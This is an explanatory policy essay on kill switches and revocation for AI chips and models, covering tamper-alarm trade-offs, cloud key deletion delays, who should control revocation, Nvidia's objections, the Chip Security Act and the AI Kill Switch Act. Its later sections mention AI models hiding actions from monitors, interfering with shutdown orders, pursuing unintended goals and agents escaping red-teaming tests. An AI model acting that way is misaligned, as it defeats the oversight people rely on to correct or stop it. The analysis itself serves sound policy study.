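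False alarms have to be very rare. If the company sealed each of its 10,000 accelerators in its own enclosure, and each enclosure had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the company would lose about ten accelerators a year, worth $300,000 in total. If thieves broke into one enclosure a year, only one alarm in eleven would be genuine, so *p* would be about 9%. Even if a thief was certain to defeat a reversible lock, the harm from one stolen accelerator would have to exceed $330,000 to justify destroying an accelerator whenever its alarm went off.

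Making the enclosure harder to defeat can increase the losses from false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling one. With ten such sensors, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the company would lose about 100 accelerators a year instead of ten. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms, but it would also let a thief set off one sensor without triggering the response.

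These averages also hide the worst case. If a cooling failure heated the whole building, thousands of enclosures might respond on the same afternoon.

The guarantee processor, which enforces the rules in a flexHEG device, poses a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the results of several processors from different manufacturers, to guard against a backdoor in one of them. They warn that this may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. If the device stopped whenever the processors disagreed, one compromised processor could stop it. With three processors and a two-thirds vote, a saboteur would need to control two.

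### An election that nobody could count

Careful people also lose keys by accident. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for encryption researchers, announced that it couldn't decrypt the results of its own election. Decryption required key parts from all three trustees, and one had irretrievably lost theirs. The association reran the election and changed the rule so that any two trustees could decrypt the result.

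If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing their part, the old rule, which required all three parts, would fail 5.9% of the time, while the new rule, which requires any two, would fail about 0.12% of the time. But the new rule would also let two dishonest trustees read the votes together.

The company would face the same choice if it split a backup of its wrapping key into seven shares. With a threshold of five, thieves would need five corrupt custodians, but saboteurs would need only three. On the earlier assumption that each custodian is corrupt with probability 0.05, sabotage would be about 600 times as likely as theft. With a threshold of four, either attack would need four corrupt custodians and have a 0.019% chance. A threshold of four makes more sense if the company fears losing the key as much as leaking it.

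### Waiting periods for cloud keys

The three largest cloud providers make customers wait before a deleted key is gone for good, though Microsoft lets some customers skip the wait.

| Service | Possible wait | Default | Can the customer cut the wait short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7–30 days | 30 days | No |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 24 hours to 120 days | 30 days | No, but import-only keys can have no wait at all |
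| Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM | 7–90 days | 90 days | Yes, unless "purge protection" is on |

In all three, the key stops working during the wait, but the customer can still restore it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says deletion may take up to a day longer than scheduled. It advises customers who aren't sure to disable a key instead of deleting it, and lets them set an alarm for any attempt to use a key awaiting deletion. According to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, a restored key is disabled, so someone must enable it before it works again.

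A month isn't always long enough to discover a mistake. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key and watching the logs before scheduling its destruction. If a program that runs once a quarter might need the key, the customer should wait until it has run successfully. The customer also has to plan ahead, because Google Cloud's *Key version states* specifies that a key's waiting period is fixed when the key is created.

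On Azure, a user deletes a key, and then someone with a separate permission purges it to make the deletion permanent. Microsoft suggests giving the purge permission to a different trusted person, which works like a small quorum. But on Managed HSM, according to Microsoft, a crypto officer can both recover and purge deleted keys, so one officer can cut short the waiting period before permanent deletion. Purge protection prevents this, but Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete overview* notes that it's off by default. Once it's on for a key vault, customers can't turn it off, according to the security company Trend Micro.

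One of these delays has already stopped criminals from locking a company out of its data. Microsoft (2025) described criminals who copied a company's cloud data, deleted much of the original along with backups, encrypted some of what remained under a new key and then deleted that key. The news site The Record reports that the company recovered the key. The delay didn't protect the data the criminals had already copied or erased, and they still demanded a ransom.

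The waiting period also protects an attacker's access. Intruders who control an administrator's account can cancel a deletion that the company ordered to keep them out. With purge protection on, the company can't shorten the wait. It can remove the intruders' permissions, but until the wait ends, it relies on a change that can be reversed.

Copies of a key may remain after the waiting period ends. Google says key material can stay in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time, or up to 75 days after the customer's request under the default settings, although customers can't recover it. AWS doesn't erase keys from backups of clusters in CloudHSM, its service for dedicated security modules, so the customer must find and delete those backups too.

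### Smaller batches

For accelerators, the simplest way to reduce the cost of a mistake is to make each irreversible action affect fewer chips. Petrie's separate keys for separate batches would do this, at least when the stolen chips come from the same batch. With one key for all 10,000 accelerators, stopping the 500 stolen ones would cost the company $285 million in working chips. With the same *p* and *r* as before, the harm would have to exceed $6.3 billion to justify revocation. With ten batches and all the stolen chips in one of them, that threshold would fall to about $330 million.

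But the authoriser then has ten keys to protect and back up instead of one. If it keeps them all in one module under the same administrators, a saboteur could still delete all ten at once.

### Lock first, destroy later

The company could also combine the two kinds of revocation by locking the accelerators immediately and destroying them only if nobody has found a mistake after 30 days.

To compare the options, we assume that the accelerators would stay locked after any real threat, so the company regrets destroying them only if the threat was false. We also assume that the 5% risk of someone undoing the lock is spread evenly over a year, and that half of all mistakes are discovered within 30 days.

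| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Reversible lock only | 4.5% of *H* |
| Destruction at once | $30 million |
| Lock, then destruction after 30 days | 0.37% of *H*, plus $15 million |

On these figures, the staged approach is cheapest when the possible harm is between about $360 million and $4.1 billion. Below that range, the reversible lock alone is cheapest. Above it, immediate permanent revocation is cheapest because even a 30-day wait is too long. The calculation leaves out the work lost while the accelerators are locked, which would add to the cost of both options that start with a lock if the alarm was false.

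With Petrie's licences, the authoriser could immediately stop signing licences for a batch and destroy that batch's key a month later. The stolen chips would halt when their allowances ran out, and the company would have a month to recover them or discover that someone had miscounted the stock. During that month, anyone who stole the signing key could revive the chips.

Staged revocation doesn't suit cases where someone is cutting open the enclosure, because a thief with the right tools could use those 30 days to remove the lock. The device's response therefore has to be almost immediate and based only on its sensor readings.

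## Who should hold the power to revoke?

The decision to lock or destroy the example company's stolen accelerators could belong to the company itself, the chips' manufacturer, a national regulator or a group of states. Whoever has the authority to decide may lack the means to act. For example, a regulator could order a shutdown that only a data-centre operator can carry out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a shutdown mechanism. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

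### Four candidates

The owner has the strongest claim to this power when its chips are stolen. The company knows which 500 accelerators are missing and would lose money by disabling the wrong ones, so it has good reason to check its inventory first. But a company that bought chips in order to divert them would have no reason to ask for them to be disabled, so an owner-controlled switch would not stop that kind of smuggling. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in smuggling Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

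The manufacturer could stop an owner like that. It already signs the firmware that its chips accept, and it could add licensing before the chips leave the factory. But one manufacturer's chips may run the data centres of many rival companies and governments, so a stolen key, a corrupt employee or pressure from its home government could shut them all down. The manufacturer also has commercial interests, which might make it slow to disable a big buyer's chips or tempt it to revoke access in a payment dispute.

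A national regulator answers to courts and a legislature, and it can draw on customs records and intelligence that a manufacturer doesn't have. That makes it the obvious body to authorise revocation for export controls. Foreign customers have much less protection than domestic ones, because they can't vote the government out and may struggle to challenge it in court. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly a regulator can cut off foreigners. A hospital abroad that bought licensed chips would risk being cut off for as long as it used them.

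Sharing control of revocation among several states could prevent any one government from cutting off its rivals. In the flexHEG proposal, the power to set the guarantee processor's rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, called for international cooperation on licensing GPUs in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. The main danger is deadlock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls it "extremely difficult" to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with enforcement, so flexHEG's designers want the device itself to act as the trusted third party.

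### Why outsiders could stop a flexHEG chip but not destroy it

The flexHEG designers give little explanation for keeping the destructive response separate from anything that someone could trigger remotely, but the likely reason is that an attacker could exploit a remote destruct command. Such a command would need a receiver in every device and a key to authorise it. Anyone who stole the key or found a flaw in the receiver could destroy every device within reach, and the owners could not reverse the damage. With a closed circuit that reacts only to physical intrusion, an attacker has to get to each device in person.

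Licensing deliberately lets an outside authoriser stop a chip by refusing to sign a licence. This is less dangerous than irreversible revocation because the authoriser can correct a mistake by issuing a new licence, and the owner has some time to object before the chip's allowance runs out. Licensing also has no "stop" command that an intruder on the network could forge.

The separation isn't complete, however. If the guarantee processor required a firmware update every three months, whoever signed the updates could stop every device by not releasing any. If the devices accepted only updates signed with one particular key, the signers could, even without a destruct button, make the stoppage permanent by destroying that key.

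The same technology could let a state give up its power to revoke. The proposal describes a leading AI developer placing a model on sealed devices in another country. That country would get private access that nobody could withdraw, but it couldn't alter the model or copy it elsewhere. A government that feared losing access in a crisis might value that guarantee more than a seat in a quorum.

### Nvidia's objection and the H20

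In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The quote doesn't name the experts or describe a test on an H20.

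Nvidia responded the following week in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the statement to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He assured Beijing that the company's chips had no kill switch and urged Washington not to require one.

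Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut down a system. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government kept copies of the keys as a backdoor. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor made users distrust it.

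The comparison only partly fits chip licensing. The Clipper Chip was meant to let officials read private messages, whereas a licence check doesn't read a customer's data, and a thief who stole the authoriser's key couldn't use it to decrypt that data. But both depend on somebody guarding a few very powerful secrets. Nvidia is right to worry about that, because a key that controlled a million accelerators would attract some of the world's most capable hackers.

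Reber also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely, because these features are optional software that the user controls. He compares a hardware kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake.

This argument from consent is reasonable for honest customers, but it fails when the customer is a smuggler. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and that customers can choose whether to install it. The software shows that checking a chip's location doesn't require a hidden backdoor. It would help the example company look for its stolen accelerators if the thieves left it running, but a smuggler would not install it.

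Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since a Chinese customer who suspects a kill switch may buy from someone else, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

### Three replies to Nvidia

Publishing the design would address the complaint about secrecy. The flexHEG proposal calls for fully open-source designs that anyone can audit. A published design doesn't prove that the chip in a particular server matches it, so the proposal also calls for a supply chain that all the parties can monitor. China's regulator would presumably want to inspect the factory or take some chips apart before accepting assurances from Nvidia or the US government that the chips match the design.

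Requiring several signatures would remove the single point of failure for forged licences. It does less about wrongful refusals, because refusing a licence is how the authoriser revokes access. Suppose there are five authorisers:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Stolen keys needed to forge one | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five authorisers had to sign a licence, forging one would be very difficult, but any one of them could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring three of the five signatures looks like a sensible compromise, unless three of the authorisers are close allies.

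The third reply is to limit the power to stolen or diverted chips. This limit is hard to enforce in hardware because a chip can check whether a licence has a valid signature, but not why an authoriser withheld a licence. An authoriser who can refuse a licence for a stolen chip can therefore refuse one for any chip.

The security module that signs the licences could enforce the limit. It could renew every licence automatically unless it received a theft report signed by the chip's owner. The example company could then cut off its 500 stolen accelerators, but a regulator acting alone couldn't cut off the other 9,500. Diverted chips would probably need a separate rule, because an owner who had smuggled them would never sign the report. For those, the module might accept a court's signature instead, which would give judges the final decision.

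### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro smuggling charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. When negotiators took up the idea in July, along with two other chip measures, Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures in early December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). On December 8 a senior House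 Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) reported that the House could vote that week. The bill isn't law yet, and Nvidia helped get a different chip measure removed from the previous year's bill.

#### What the text requires

The U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, sets out the requirements in detail, though negotiators may have changed some of them since. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could choose among several methods, including:

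- regular inspections at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" checks of a chip's location.

In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A thief who extracted the chip's private key could fool the server by answering from another machine near the server.

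Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random. A company that knew the date could put things in order beforehand.

None of these methods stops a chip. The amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce could still require them under another law. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, but the June wording doesn't prohibit them.

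Within two years, Commerce would have to review possible stronger controls, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027, but the stronger controls might not be required until the end of 2030.

The amendment wouldn't help the example company much. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, and thieves wouldn't add a tracking mechanism before smuggling the accelerators out. If the company kept its accelerators in a foreign data centre, a ping check might reveal that 500 of them had moved, but those 500 would still work.

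In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. The second measure would have amounted to a reversible shutdown. The June amendment contains only the tracking measure.

#### Is chip tracking feasible?

SIA (2026), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, opposed the bill in March, calling the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It warned that rushing them into law could damage global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have NIST and industry experts evaluate the technology before requiring it.

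Foster, who was a particle physicist and chip designer before entering politics, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review in November that representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, had privately assured him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they put nothing in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

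Foster cosponsors the bill, so he isn't neutral, but his account is believable because Nvidia has already built its own location software. However, his account only addresses feasibility, and a feasible mechanism can still be untested against smugglers who have the chip in their hands. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also argues that required location checks would give hackers new ways into the chips. That risk is real but smaller than the risk from a kill switch. A hacker who took over a well-isolated location check might learn where a chip was or make it report the wrong place, whereas one who took over a kill switch could stop the chip.

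### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* deals with AI models instead of chips. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and they bring in at least $500 million a year.

Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, end users' access and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include:

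- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down;
- unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, that is nearly 15 times its average daily income from the technology.

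The shutdown is reversible by design. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights, so it couldn't comply by destroying the wrapping key unless it kept another way to read them. The bill doesn't require changes to chips.

Feldgoise and colleagues link to similar proposals in other kill-switch bills in Congress and in a September executive order from California's governor. The UK government rejected a kill switch the same month.

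| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Location checks | Reversible shutdown | Permanent disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | In the House text of the defence bill | Yes, or another way to detect diversion | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | No | Yes | No |
| UK kill switch | The government rejected it in September | No | No | No |

### Disputes over when and how to use a kill switch

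In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They connect the demand for kill switches to a series of incidents with "rogue" AI in the summer of 2026, and cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted to pause AI development.

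The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this question, but its trigger for emergency orders is open to dispute. Lieu's office described the bill as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)), but the text allows an emergency order only after an incident. Some of the listed incidents don't require any harm. For example, a model hiding one action from a monitor would qualify, although the government's response would have to be proportionate.

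The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment, but doesn't define the other kinds of structured testing. If an AI agent broke out of a red-teaming test and into another company's computers, the developer could argue that the test was still running, and the government could reply that the environment was no longer controlled. Agents have already escaped from tests, so Congress would do well to clarify the exclusion in the bill.

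How broadly to revoke access depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues compare disconnecting one chip with cutting the power to a whole data centre, and note that broader measures cause more disruption. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block the criminal's account or internet address. An AI agent that has escaped without its developer noticing might call for several broader measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

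The government's emergency power under the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the people able to shut a model down. It applies to companies that offer large commercial models and meet a revenue threshold. Thieves running stolen weights on their own servers wouldn't meet that threshold, and wouldn't obey an order anyway. A data-centre operator that only rented out the chips probably wouldn't be covered either, even if no one else could cut the power to them.

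A company that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case, so a mistaken shutdown might last for months. If the company won, it could restart the model from the preserved weights, which would be impossible if the order had required destroying them.
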